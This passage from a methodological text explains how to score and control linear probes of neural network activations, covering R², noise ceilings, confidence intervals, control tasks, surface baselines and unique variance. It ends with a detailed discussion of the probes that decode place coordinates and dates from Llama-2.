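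A similar choice arises with several targets. By default, scikit-learn gives each target's R² equal weight, but it can also weight them by variance. Weighting by variance is equivalent to pooling the squared errors, which gave 0.86 instead of 0.70 in the earlier example with latitude and longitude. With equal weights, one very low score can dominate the average. If nine targets score 0.80 and one scores −42, the average is −3.5. The individual scores, or at least their median, are more informative.

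### When an in-sample score is defensible

An unpenalised probe with more weights than items can fit pure noise, which makes its in-sample score uninformative. In the wing study, which has two inputs and 55 cases, fitting noise would give an in-sample R² of only about 0.04.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) has a better justification for in-sample scores than a small d. It trains small networks to predict the next step of a random walk on a grid, then fits linear probes for quantities such as the walker's position and the time elapsed. It fits and scores the probes on every possible walk of at most eight steps, so there are no other walks of that length to generalise to. With four moves, there are 87,380 walks if nothing blocks the path, far more than the number of activation entries in networks this small, so a random held-out set would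 give almost the same score. In-sample scores are harder to defend when the items are a sample from a larger population, as names, sentences and films nearly always are.

### Noisy targets and the noise ceiling

Noise in the target limits the R² a probe can reach. A probe for a town's latitude could in principle reach an R² of 1 because latitude is exact, but a film's rating depends partly on who happened to rate it. If a stable part of the rating accounts for a share q of the variance and the rest is noise, even a perfect prediction of the stable part has an R² of only q and a correlation of √q with the rating. This limit is called the noise ceiling, and q is the reliability of the target.

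Estimating q requires repeated measurements. If two people rate every film and their noise is independent, the correlation between their ratings estimates q for a single rater. For the average of k raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives

q_k = kq / (1 + (k − 1)q).

If ratings from any two raters correlate at 0.40, the ceiling on R² is 0.40 for one person's ratings and 0.87 for the average of ten. Collecting more ratings can therefore raise a probe's R² without any change in the network. With many raters, a researcher can estimate the ceiling by splitting them into halves, correlating the two sets of averages and applying the formula with k = 2.

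Correlation and R² are easy to mix up. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) cites earlier work showing that researchers often treat split-half reliability as the upper limit on correlation, when it is the limit on R². *TRIBE* (2025), which presents a network that predicts brain responses to films, divides its correlation by the correct ceiling for a correlation and gets 0.54, but describes this as 54% of the explainable variance. The share of variance is the square, about 29%. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) avoids this mistake by squaring the ceiling before dividing shares of variance by it.

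Dividing by a low ceiling can make a weak result look strong. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used ridge regression on language-model activations to predict the brain responses of people listening to a story. For English listeners, Llama-2-7B reached a correlation of 0.213 against a ceiling of 0.251, or 0.85 after dividing. That corresponds to roughly 72% of the explainable variance but less than 5% of the variance the scanner recorded. The ratio becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to zero, so *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) raises every ceiling below 0.25 to 0.25. A correlation of 0.04 with a ceiling of 0.05 then gives a ratio of 0.16 instead of 0.80.

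Dividing by a ceiling also assumes that the noise is independent between measurements. *The shuffle estimator for explainable variance in fMRI experiments* (2014) shows that explainable variance is overestimated when correlated noise is ignored. The ceiling is then too high, and the model looks worse than it is. The ceiling can also be too low when it comes from agreement between people, as in the study by Guo, Wu and Yiu. Anything peculiar to one person then counts as noise, although a model fitted to that person could predict it. For film ratings, the researcher has to decide whether individual taste is noise or part of the target.

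Some noise can be calculated without repeating the measurements. In the introspection study, each detection rate came from 100 trials, so a true rate p has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/100. If the rates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which is a guess, sampling noise would make up about 3% of their variance. The R² of 0.444 would then be well below the ceiling, and the shortfall would have to come from the probe, the number of concepts or information missing from the vectors. Dividing R² by the ceiling does not correct for a probe that had too little training data, because the ceiling is the limit for a perfect predictor.

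### How uncertain the score is

An R² from a small sample can be very imprecise. Hawinkel and colleagues predicted five traits of 62 rapeseed plants from the activity of 5,000 genes, which resembles a probing study with few items and many activation dimensions. R² was 0.72 for leaf width (95% interval 0.58 to 0.86), 0.42 for the number of seeds (0.03 to 0.82), and 0.19 for the number of leaves (−0.30 to 0.67). Although the last two estimates differ by 0.23, there is not enough data to tell which of those two traits is more predictable.

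In five-fold cross-validation, dividing the standard deviation of the fold scores by √5 tends to give too small a standard error, because the folds are not independent. Any two training sets share three-quarters of their items, and each test item is in the training data for the other four folds. Hawinkel and colleagues instead estimate the variance of the squared error with a nested scheme from Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), then combine it with the variance of the reference error and the correlation between the two errors.

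With a separate test set, the bootstrap is simpler. The researcher draws items from the test set with replacement until she has a sample of the same size, computes R², repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results. This measures uncertainty about the test items for one fitted probe, but not how much the probe would change with other training data. To compare two layers, she should score both on the same resampled items and take the difference, because the two probes usually make large errors on the same items. If she refits the probe on each resample, she has to keep all copies of an item in the same fold, or the probe will be tested on items it was trained on.

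When items come in groups, the researcher should resample whole groups to compute the interval. The surface-orientation study tested its probe on 256 pixels from each of 327 images. If errors within an image had a correlation of 0.2, these 83,712 pixels would provide only as much information as about 1,600 independent ones. Resampling individual pixels would then make the interval about seven times too narrow.

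Having few groups limits what any method can do. Guo, Wu and Yiu used existing brain scans of 112 people, but the data covered only three languages, and languages are the units when estimating the effect of distance between them. When they resampled whole languages, they got a wider interval than their standard model gave. Even that interval is unreliable, because one in nine such resamples contains the same language three times. They present the effect as descriptive and still to be tested on ten or more languages, which seems right.

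R² also depends on the number of training items. Hawinkel and colleagues therefore define it for a prediction method trained on n items. In the earlier table, where half the variance was signal, a ridge probe on 4,096 features scored 0.11 with 2,000 items and 0.38 with 16,000. With 2,000 items and the same total signal spread over only 768 features, the probe would score about 0.33. A small network could therefore score higher than a large one just because its activations have fewer features. This effect is weaker when the signal lies along a few high-variance directions. To check whether more data would raise the score, the researcher can refit the probe on a quarter, a half and all of the training items. If R² is still rising at the end, it understates what a linear probe could read from that layer.

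### What to report beside R²

Besides R² and its interval, a reader needs the number of items and groups, the reference mean, the target's standard deviation and the score on shuffled targets. Three further results are easy to produce and can reveal different problems.

A rank correlation is useful for skewed targets such as population. If R² is high and the rank correlation is low, the probe has probably learned to recognise a few extreme items.

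The median absolute error is the size of a typical prediction error, in degrees, years or rating points. A few large errors hardly affect it but can dominate the root mean squared error, so it is useful to report both. For towns, a median of 3 degrees with a root mean squared error of 15 suggests that the probe's predictions are usually close but occasionally very far off.

The third is a plot of predicted against true values for held-out items. Scikit-learn's *Plotting Cross-Validated Predictions* shows how to draw one from cross-validation, where each point comes from a probe that was not trained on that item. If the penalty is too strong, the cloud of points is flatter than the diagonal. If the predictions are offset, the cloud lies above or below it. If the probe only distinguishes countries or periods, the points form clumps along the diagonal, with little or no slope inside each clump.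 All of these patterns can occur at the same R².

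## Which baselines and controls a score needs

A town's name determines its latitude, so the information is in the input before the network computes anything. A held-out R² of 0.9 therefore shows only that a linear probe can extract latitude from the activations, not that the network added it. To interpret the score, we need to know how well the same probe can predict latitude from something simpler.

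### The input already contains the answer

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make this point with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Write T for the target, S for the sentence and R for the activation. The network can lose information but cannot add any, so

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

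They also assume that no two sentences give exactly the same activation, which is almost certain when activations are long lists of real numbers. One could then in principle recover each sentence from its activation, so activations from BERT, the language model they studied, hold exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentences do. The same is true of an untrained network if it also gives every sentence a different activation.

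A probe provides only a lower bound on mutual information. For a normally distributed target, a held-out R² implies at least

−½ log₂(1 − R²)

bits, which is 1 bit for an R² of 0.75. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe, however complex. They see no difference, in terms of information, between a probe that finds structure in the activations and one that learns the task itself.

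Ease of access matters too. An encrypted letter holds the same information as the original, but nobody can read it without the key. Mutual information doesn't capture this difference because it is defined without limits on computing power or on knowledge of how inputs relate to targets. A network's later layers have both limits, and they start by taking weighted sums of the activation, so it is worth measuring what a weighted sum can recover. Pimentel and colleagues themselves point out that "ease of extraction" needs a formal definition. Held-out R² can serve as one if the kind of probe and the number of training items stay fixed.

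A network can fail to extract useful information from its input, as an experiment in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) shows. A world model received episodes in which each value of one input channel depended partly on the previous value, and the strength of this dependence varied between episodes. Ridge regression on products of successive input frames recovered the strength with an R² of 0.81. Linear probes and small neural networks applied to the model's internal state did no better than on shuffled targets. Probes for a known function of the same states scored 0.85 to 1.0, so the probing method worked. Vakalis then added the strength as a training target, and R² rose to 0.78 in one training run. In a second run, the model memorised its training episodes until Vakalis gave the new target ten times more weight. The analysis is exploratory and covers one artificial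 environment.

### Shuffled targets

The easiest control is to shuffle the targets among the items and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of λ and layer. If the shuffled R² is well above zero, test data has leaked into the procedure, for example through copies of one item in both the training and test sets or a layer chosen by its test score. Repeating the shuffle also gives a p-value, which can be no smaller than 1/11 with ten shuffles or 0.001 with 999.

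Beating the shuffled-target control proves little, because a well-penalised probe scores about 0 on it. A probe can beat that score using any real association between activations and target, including one that comes entirely from text length.

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* shuffled each target ten times and reported the "probe error reduction", one minus the ratio of the real error to the average shuffled error. With squared errors, this equals R² if the probe trained on shuffled targets does as well as guessing the mean. If that probe overfits, the measure overstates the real probe's accuracy. In the earlier table for 4,096 features and 8,000 items, the OLS probe had an R² of −0.02 when half the variance was signal and −1.05 on pure noise. Its squared errors were therefore 1.02 and 2.05 times the target's variance, so the error reduction would be 0.50 even though the probe does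 slightly worse than guessing the mean.

The way a researcher shuffles the targets determines what the comparison tests. Shuffling latitudes only among towns in the same country preserves each country's average. In Barenholtz's data, 96% of the variance lies between countries, so a probe trained on the shuffled targets could still score up to 0.96 on the true latitudes. The real probe's advantage over this control would measure only the information in the activations about location within a country.

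*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to positions in a text. Its probes predict whether an activation from a language model's written reasoning will succeed when the researchers patch it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

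### An untrained network of the same shape

A network with random weights computes activations that depend on the words and their order, and a linear probe can often recover some of the words from those activations. Endings such as "-ville" and "-grad" correlate with a town's location, so a latitude probe on an untrained network may well score above zero. Subtracting that score from the trained network's score removes what the architecture and the input text provide without training the network.

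*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes this comparison as a general hypothesis test. The title refers to a brain-scanning demonstration in which a careless analysis found activity in a dead fish. For probing, the test eliminated some apparent discoveries and substantially reduced the effects that standard analyses report. To make the comparison fair, a researcher should choose λ and the layer separately for the untrained network and repeat the test with several sets of random weights.

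A probe can score higher on a trained network than on an untrained one for uninteresting reasons. For example, training may only have made word frequency easier to read, and frequency may predict the target. A more specific control is a network trained the same way except for the factor under study.

Vakalis used this kind of control in another set of experiments. A world model received images generated from four hidden coordinates, along with a conspicuous but irrelevant pattern. A linear probe could read the coordinates from the images themselves with an R² of about 0.85. Vakalis therefore counted a coordinate as present in the model only if a ridge probe's R² exceeded the scores from two control models by a set margin. One control model was trained only to reconstruct the images, and the other was trained on shuffled targets. Shuffling usually changes what the probe learns, but here it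 changed what the network learned.

A model that learned to predict one number computed from the coordinates had an R² of 0.10 for all four together, below the threshold of 0.37. When it learned to predict all four, R² was 0.77. In a further series, Vakalis raised the number of independent quantities in the training target from one to four, and the number of coordinates above the threshold also rose from one to four. The reconstruction control matters because R² would have been above zero even without any such target. The count depends somewhat on the threshold. In one training run, a coordinate outside the target also passed under some versions of the threshold rule.

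### Random labels for each word

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses the concern that a probe might learn its task by memorising words. If "walk" is usually a verb in the training data, a probe that recognises the word can label it correctly without using any grammatical information in the activation. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang created a control task by giving each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

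They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, with 45 possible tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 20 points higher on the random one, which is a good reason to use simple probes. But the linear probe still scored 71.2% on the random task, so linearity doesn't prevent memorisation. Hewitt and Liang found that penalising squared weights could raise selectivity, but that aiming only to reduce overfitting, as is usual, did not ensure this. The λ that predicts best on held-out items may therefore not be the most selective.

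Selectivity also changed their comparison of layers. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that probes may score higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to access there.

The method has had a mixed reception. Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction it is based on. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) probes a model with prompts instead of a separate classifier. Its probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the worst probe tested by selectivity, although another experiment in the paper gave evidence against that ranking. The paper attributes this to the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels. Activations that make a word easy to identify also help with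 random labels, so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe.

Researchers still use it. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds a control task for part-of-speech tagging in the same way, and Barez and colleagues present selectivity as a baseline for probe performance. A probe can be selective by relying on something correlated with the property, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property itself. For example, many English adverbs end in "-ly", so a probe that relies on word endings can predict real tags better than random ones, which do not follow word endings.

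For a numerical target, the equivalent control gives each distinct word a random number. This is informative for reading times, where the same words recur in the training and test data. It adds nothing for a list of towns in which every test name is new, because the probe can't use memorised values and the control is the same as shuffling the targets.

### Surface features

Length, frequency, position and simple word counts often predict a target well. A surface baseline fits a regression to such features without using the network. It should have its own penalty and include sensible transformations, such as the logarithm of length. Otherwise, the activations may score higher only because they capture a nonlinear relationship that the baseline missed.

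The right baseline features depend on the target. *Why2Speak* (2026), which probes a model's decision whether to act, compares its probes with a classifier that uses only weighted word counts. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) fits ridge probes for chemical properties to a network that generates molecules, and runs the same regression on atom counts and structural fingerprints. When one of the counts is the target, the researchers remove that column because the baseline could otherwise read the target directly from its input.

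Sometimes a surface feature is hard to remove. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tests whether activations show that a problem contains a corrupted value. Changing a value also changes its digits, size or length, so those features correlate with the label. The researchers therefore trained probes on some types of error and tested them on a type left out of training.

Testing a probe on data from a new source can reveal that it depends on features nobody thought to measure. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) tried to read language proficiency from the activations of seven text-embedding models. They used 6,049 learner essays from nine collections in seven languages, graded on the European scale from A1 to C2, and fitted linear and nonlinear probes at every fifth layer. For a surface baseline, they fitted XGBoost,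 a flexible method based on decision trees, to only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

The scores are quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large misses more than small ones.

| Test essays | Probes, average | Surface baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same collections as the training essays | 0.587 | 0.446 | 0.141 |
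| From a collection left out of training | 0.379 | 0.336 | 0.043 |

The probes lost 35% of their score on new collections and most of their lead over three crude features. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned properties of the collections, such as language and topic, instead of a general scale of proficiency. The probes could easily do this because the collections differ in proficiency. In the Italian collection, 96% of the essays are at A2 or B1, while in one of the English collections 76% are at B2 or above. If we number the five levels they used from 1 to 5, the collection alone explains 17% of the variance in level.

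Part of the drop may come from how the collections were labeled and which levels they cover, rather than from the activations. One collection takes its levels from the course each student attended and another from judges' comparisons of pairs of essays, so B1 may not mean the same thing in both. Some collections also cover only a few levels, which tends to lower kappa for the same reason that a narrow range lowers R². Both problems affect the surface baseline too, so the shrinking difference between the probe and that baseline is better evidence than the drop itself.

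### Matched dimensionality

Activations have thousands of columns, while a surface baseline may have three. The extra columns give little unfair advantage on held-out data if the items are independent, because irrelevant columns tend to lower R². They matter more when items are related. For example, if a researcher gives each distinct word a random vector of 4,096 numbers, a probe can use these meaningless vectors to memorise each word's average target and predict it when the word recurs.

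Pimentel and colleagues use a baseline of this kind, replacing each activation with a vector that depends only on the word. For part-of-speech tagging, their estimates of the information in BERT's activations exceeded this baseline in five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, the estimates exceeded the baseline in all the languages they analysed, but by at most 12%.

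Recordings over time have a similar problem because neighbouring moments are alike. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* found that language-model features never beat both a simple baseline and the best control. Its controls included random features with the same number of columns as the real features, and another set that also changed as slowly over time. These two were among the controls that most often scored highest. Random features contain no language, so when they predict a brain recording as well as a model does, the model's score is not evidence of shared language processing.

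The paper shows convincingly that a prediction score isn't enough, but its negative result is much weaker evidence about language models in general, as it acknowledges. A known signal planted in simulated data passed every test, so the method can detect an effect. But the real features had to beat the best of eight kinds of control, which is harder than beating any one of them when scores are noisy. Some of the controls, such as model features with the layers swapped or the words reordered, also contain real information about language. Only 35 of the 414 raw correlations were positive, and 378 of the comparisons came from a single dataset.

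### Correlated targets and unique variance

Long texts tend to be harder to read, so a probe for difficulty can score well on activations that encode only text length. If length and difficulty correlate at 0.8, predicting difficulty linearly from length alone gives an R² of 0.64.

To find out what the activations add, the researcher fits three models on the same folds: one with length, one with the activations and one with both. The unique R² of a feature set is

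unique R² = R² of both sets − R² of the other set alone.

Suppose the held-out R² is 0.50 for length alone, 0.62 for the activations alone and 0.65 for both together. The unique R² is then 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15 for the activations and 0.65 − 0.62 = 0.03 for length. The remaining 0.47 is shared, meaning either set can predict it. About three-quarters of the activations' 0.62 could therefore come from length.

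The calculation can't determine which feature set the shared part belongs to. If long texts are harder because they are long, removing length also removes part of the difficulty, so a small unique R² doesn't prove that the network lacks a measure of difficulty. Two feature sets can also overlap heavily and score about the same. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) predicted the brain activity of people listening to a story in Mandarin, English or French. BERT's activations explained some variance that static word vectors didn't, but they did not consistently predict better overall.

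Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* that regressing out a noisy version of a feature removes only part of the feature. In one of their examples, the noisy version correlates with the true one at 0.7. Suppose the target is the true feature and the activations contain it exactly, but the researcher controls for the noisy version. The joint R² is 1 and the baseline R² is 0.49, so the activations get a unique R² of 0.51 even though they contain nothing except the feature the researcher meant to remove.

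### A separate penalty for each feature set

The joint model works badly if both feature sets share one λ. Suppose there are 1,000 items and 4,096 standardised activation entries that need λ = 4,000. With the same penalty, a single standardised column for length keeps only 1,000/(1,000 + 4,000), or 20%, of its OLS weight. If length is uncorrelated with the activations, its contribution to R² falls from 0.50 to 0.18. The joint model may then score below length alone, which would give the activations a negative unique R². A small λ would suit length but let the activations overfit.

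Banded ridge regression solves this by giving each feature set, or band, its own penalty. With activations X and surface features Z, it minimises

‖y − Xw − Zv‖² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂‖v‖².

Cross-validation chooses both penalties together. It can make λ₁ so large that the activations contribute almost nothing to the prediction, so the joint model should rarely do much worse than a model that uses only the surface features. Trying ten values of each penalty means testing 100 combinations, compared with ten for a single penalty, and each additional band multiplies the number by ten.

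Ordinary ridge software can fit this model, because multiplying Z by √(λ₁/λ₂) and using the penalty λ₁ for every column gives the same predictions. For λ₁ = 4,000 and λ₂ = 1, the researcher would multiply the length column by about 63. Standardising the columns again afterwards would undo the difference in penalties.

### Reading times against surprisal

Reading research has long compared models this way. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) describes the usual design, in which researchers fit one regression with baseline predictors and another that adds the predictor of interest, then compare the two on held-out data. The best-known predictor from language models is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word in its context, and words with higher surprisal take longer to read.

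*Probing for Reading Times* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's activations predict reading times better than this single number. The study used eye-tracking data for English, Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, and activation vectors of 2,048 numbers from each of the 24 layers of the multilingual model mGPT. The penalised regressions also included standard psycholinguistic predictors. The table shows how much each addition reduced the mean squared error, in squared milliseconds, for the Provo data, in which 84 people read 55 English passages.

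| Reading measure | Surprisal | Activations, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation on the word | 2.3 | 17.9 |
| All fixations before the eyes leave the word | 40.0 | 57.2 |
| Total time, including rereading | 290.6 | 198.1 |

Layer 2 was best in all three rows. Tsipidi and colleagues suggest that early layers preserve properties of the word itself, which matter most when the eyes first land on it. Surprisal did better for total time in Provo, and the pattern varied in the other languages. In Turkish, surprisal reduced the error for first-pass reading by 187, while even the best layer did slightly worse than the baseline predictors alone.

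The table slightly favours the activations because it compares the best of 24 layers with a single surprisal value. However, the choice of penalties may have lowered their scores, since the search stopped at 10, which can be far too small for 2,048 activation entries, and the multilingual data had only ten passages per language for cross-validation. Combining activations and surprisal improved the Provo predictions, but the gain over surprisal alone was mostly not significant. The activations therefore add less predictive information beyond surprisal than their separate scores suggest.

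Tsipidi and colleagues also shuffled the reading times in the training data. Errors rose, as expected, but the curve across layers kept some of its shape, so some of the differences between layers may reflect how much each regression overfits. They didn't test an untrained network, because that would have taken too much compute, and shuffling doesn't replace that test. An untrained network still distinguishes words, which could be much of what a probe at layer 2 needs.

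### Predicting the activations from the features

All of these probes predict a target from the activations. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) instead use ridge regression to predict the activations from candidate features. They call this an encoding probe, after the encoding models of brain research. They fit it with all the features, remove one set, refit with a newly chosen λ, and measure the increase in unexplained variance, 1 − R². This increase is the removed features' unique R² for predicting the activations.

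The encoding probe puts different features on one scale. In a version of the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. Comparing these accuracies can't show which matters more to the activations, because the tasks differ in difficulty and number of possible answers. In the encoding probe, removing speaker identity raised the unexplained variance less than removing either phonetic or acoustic features at every layer, so speaker identity ranked below both.

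After training the model to identify speakers, Shen and colleagues found the opposite in its top layers. When they removed speaker identity, the remaining features explained almost none of the variance, while removing the phonetic features made hardly any difference. Ordinary probes could still identify speech sounds from those layers better than chance, so a property can be decodable even when it accounts for very little of the variation in the activations.

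They also used the encoding probe to separate grammar from vocabulary. In BERT and two speech models, removing grammatical features increased the unexplained variance even when static word vectors remained. They conclude that the models encode grammar beyond what the words alone explain. This is plausible, but word vectors don't perfectly record which word occurred, so the grammatical labels may also supply some of the missing information about the words.

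Rankings from an encoding probe depend on how much detail the researcher includes in the description of each feature. For example, a phonetic description that gives a probability for every sound explains more of the variance than one that gives only the most likely sound. The share of variance a feature explains also doesn't measure how important the feature is to the network. A feature that explains a thousandth of the variance could still determine the output, and only an intervention can test whether it does.

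## Places and dates decoded from Llama-2

Much of the interest in probes for latitude and death year goes back to Gurnee and Tegmark's 2023 paper *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They used ridge probes to read both quantities from Llama-2, a family of open language models, with an R² of 0.79 to 0.91. They concluded that language models learn "literal world models". Later work has reproduced the scores, but researchers still disagree about how to interpret them.

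### The scores and the first checks

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled the 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures that Barenholtz later reused. They took the places from DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia, and kept only those whose article had at least 5,000 views over three years. They limited the figures to the 350 most famous people who died in each decade. They built four smaller datasets in the same way. They ran each name through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, stored the last-token activation at every layer and chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation on the training items. Test scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The table gives R² at 60% of the way through each model, first for the ridge probe and then for a small neural network with 256 hidden units.

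| Items | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.91 / 0.93 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.86 / 0.87 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 / 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.36 / 0.31 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.84 / 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.89 / 0.88 |
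| News headlines, publication date | 0.56 / 0.47 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.75 / 0.74 |

The neural network probe barely improves on the ridge probe. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that space and time are represented linearly, or are at least linearly decodable. The result may not hold for every model. In *More than Correlation* (2023), Chen, Gan and colleagues probed two smaller language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, for the coordinates of cities, and nonlinear probes consistently beat linear ones.

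Asking for a place's latitude and longitude before giving its name made almost no difference to R², but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered R² noticeably.

Gurnee and Tegmark then fitted probes to only the k largest principal components of the activations. As k grew, the rank correlation between predictions and targets rose much faster than R². They argue that the leading components put places and people in roughly the right order, and that the probe needs the rest to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees or years. Part of the gap arises because R² is the square of the correlation when a probe is well calibrated, so a correlation of 0.70 gives an R² of 0.49. The test is better evidence for a different conclusion, that the probe doesn't depend on thousands of low-variance directions. Barenholtz found that a probe using 300 components of Llama-2-7B's activations scored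 0.86 on latitude and 0.87 on longitude, compared with 0.88 on both using all 4,096 entries.

None of this shows that the model uses the information, so Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's weights. They found several whose activity varies with location or date. The activity of one neuron in layer 19 of the 7B model has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model the titles of a song, a film and a book, each followed by "was written in 19", and fixed this neuron's activity at different values. Changing this neuron alone changed the model's prediction of the next digit in all three cases.

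They also set single neurons to zero and listed the ten passages where the model's next-token predictions worsened most. For one of the "space neurons", all ten described climate. For another, the next word was "Europe" in five of the ten. These neurons clearly affect the model's output, but the passages suggest they have more to do with climate zones and continents than with coordinates.

### If the network stored only countries

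The most important objection to the "world model" reading, which also applies to the globe probe, comes from Gurnee and Tegmark themselves. Suppose the network gives each country its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and the activation for a place records only which country it is in. Write e_France for a vector of length one in France's direction. A probe with weights

w = 46 e_France + 36 e_Japan + 0 e_Kenya + …

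then predicts a latitude of 46 for every place in France and 36 for every place in Japan. The network would contain a list of unrelated countries, and the probe would have learned the map from its training labels.

To test this, they left out one country at a time and checked where the probe placed it. If each country had its own unrelated direction, then with France left out, the training activations would not vary along France's direction. Ridge regression would give that direction no weight, and the probe would predict the constant b for every French place, which is near the average location of the training places.

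A place's "proximity error" is the share of all predictions that lie closer to its true location than its own prediction does. Random predictions score 0.5. The average error was about 0.07 for all three models when the training data included places from the same country, and rose to between 0.16 and 0.17 when that country was left out. The probe tended to put a left-out country in roughly the right direction but not in the right place.

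The probes generalized better to held-out dates than to held-out places. Leaving a whole century of deaths out of training raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119 for the 70B model, while leaving out a borough of New York City raised the error to between 0.43 and 0.47, not much better than chance.

The country result shows that the model doesn't represent countries as completely unrelated, but Gurnee and Tegmark call it only weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features. They interpret it to mean that the probe memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into degrees. They add that a hierarchy of yes/no features could give the same result if some of the features cross borders. For example, if the probe learned a weight for a southern Europe feature from Spain and Italy, that would be enough to put Portugal near them.

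### What word vectors already contain

Static word vectors, which record only which words tend to occur together, can also hold such regional features, so a large language model isn't required. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and fitted ridge probes to the averages, using Gurnee and Tegmark's train-test split.

With three sets of vectors (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText), R² was between 0.50 and 0.59 for places and between 0.42 and 0.57 for year of death. The dataset makes prediction somewhat easier, since about a quarter of the world place names include a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". But the vectors for many ordinary words also contain a little geographic information. Vectors for eastern places are more similar to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those for western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", and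 those for southern places to "dengue" and "madagascar". Barenholtz examined some 16,000 common words, and the strongest correlations with latitude or longitude were around 0.45.

Llama-2's activations contain much of the same information as the word vectors. Barenholtz removed the part of the activations that a linear map could predict from the word vectors, which was a third or less of the activations' variance. R² for places fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the coordinate and the word vectors. Removing the same amount of variance along random directions hardly changed R².

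An averaged word vector can't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Wikipedia2Vec avoids this problem by providing vectors for entities as well as words, where entities are the particular places and people that have Wikipedia articles. The table compares these vectors with two language models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B, on the test items that have an entity vector.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
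|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

The entity vectors have practically the same R² as Pythia on places, and their R² on year of death is within the margin of error of Llama-2's. However, Pythia's median error on places is half that of the entity vectors. R² depends mostly on large errors, so the entity vectors must make fewer of those than Pythia while being less precise about most places.

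The comparison mostly favours the entity vectors. Each vector already belongs to one specific place or person, whereas Llama-2 has to infer from the name which Paris is meant. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place data. They exist for only 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, and those items are easier for every method. Llama-2's R² for latitude, for example, is 0.89 on places with an entity vector and 0.70 on the rest. Barenholtz therefore presents the vectors as an existence proof that fixed word associations are enough to reproduce most of the probe's score once it is clear which place or person a name refers to.

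### What the extra accuracy consists of

Llama-2 still does better than any of the static vectors on places because it processes the name in context. Averaging the model's input vectors over a name's tokens gives an R² of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as word vectors.

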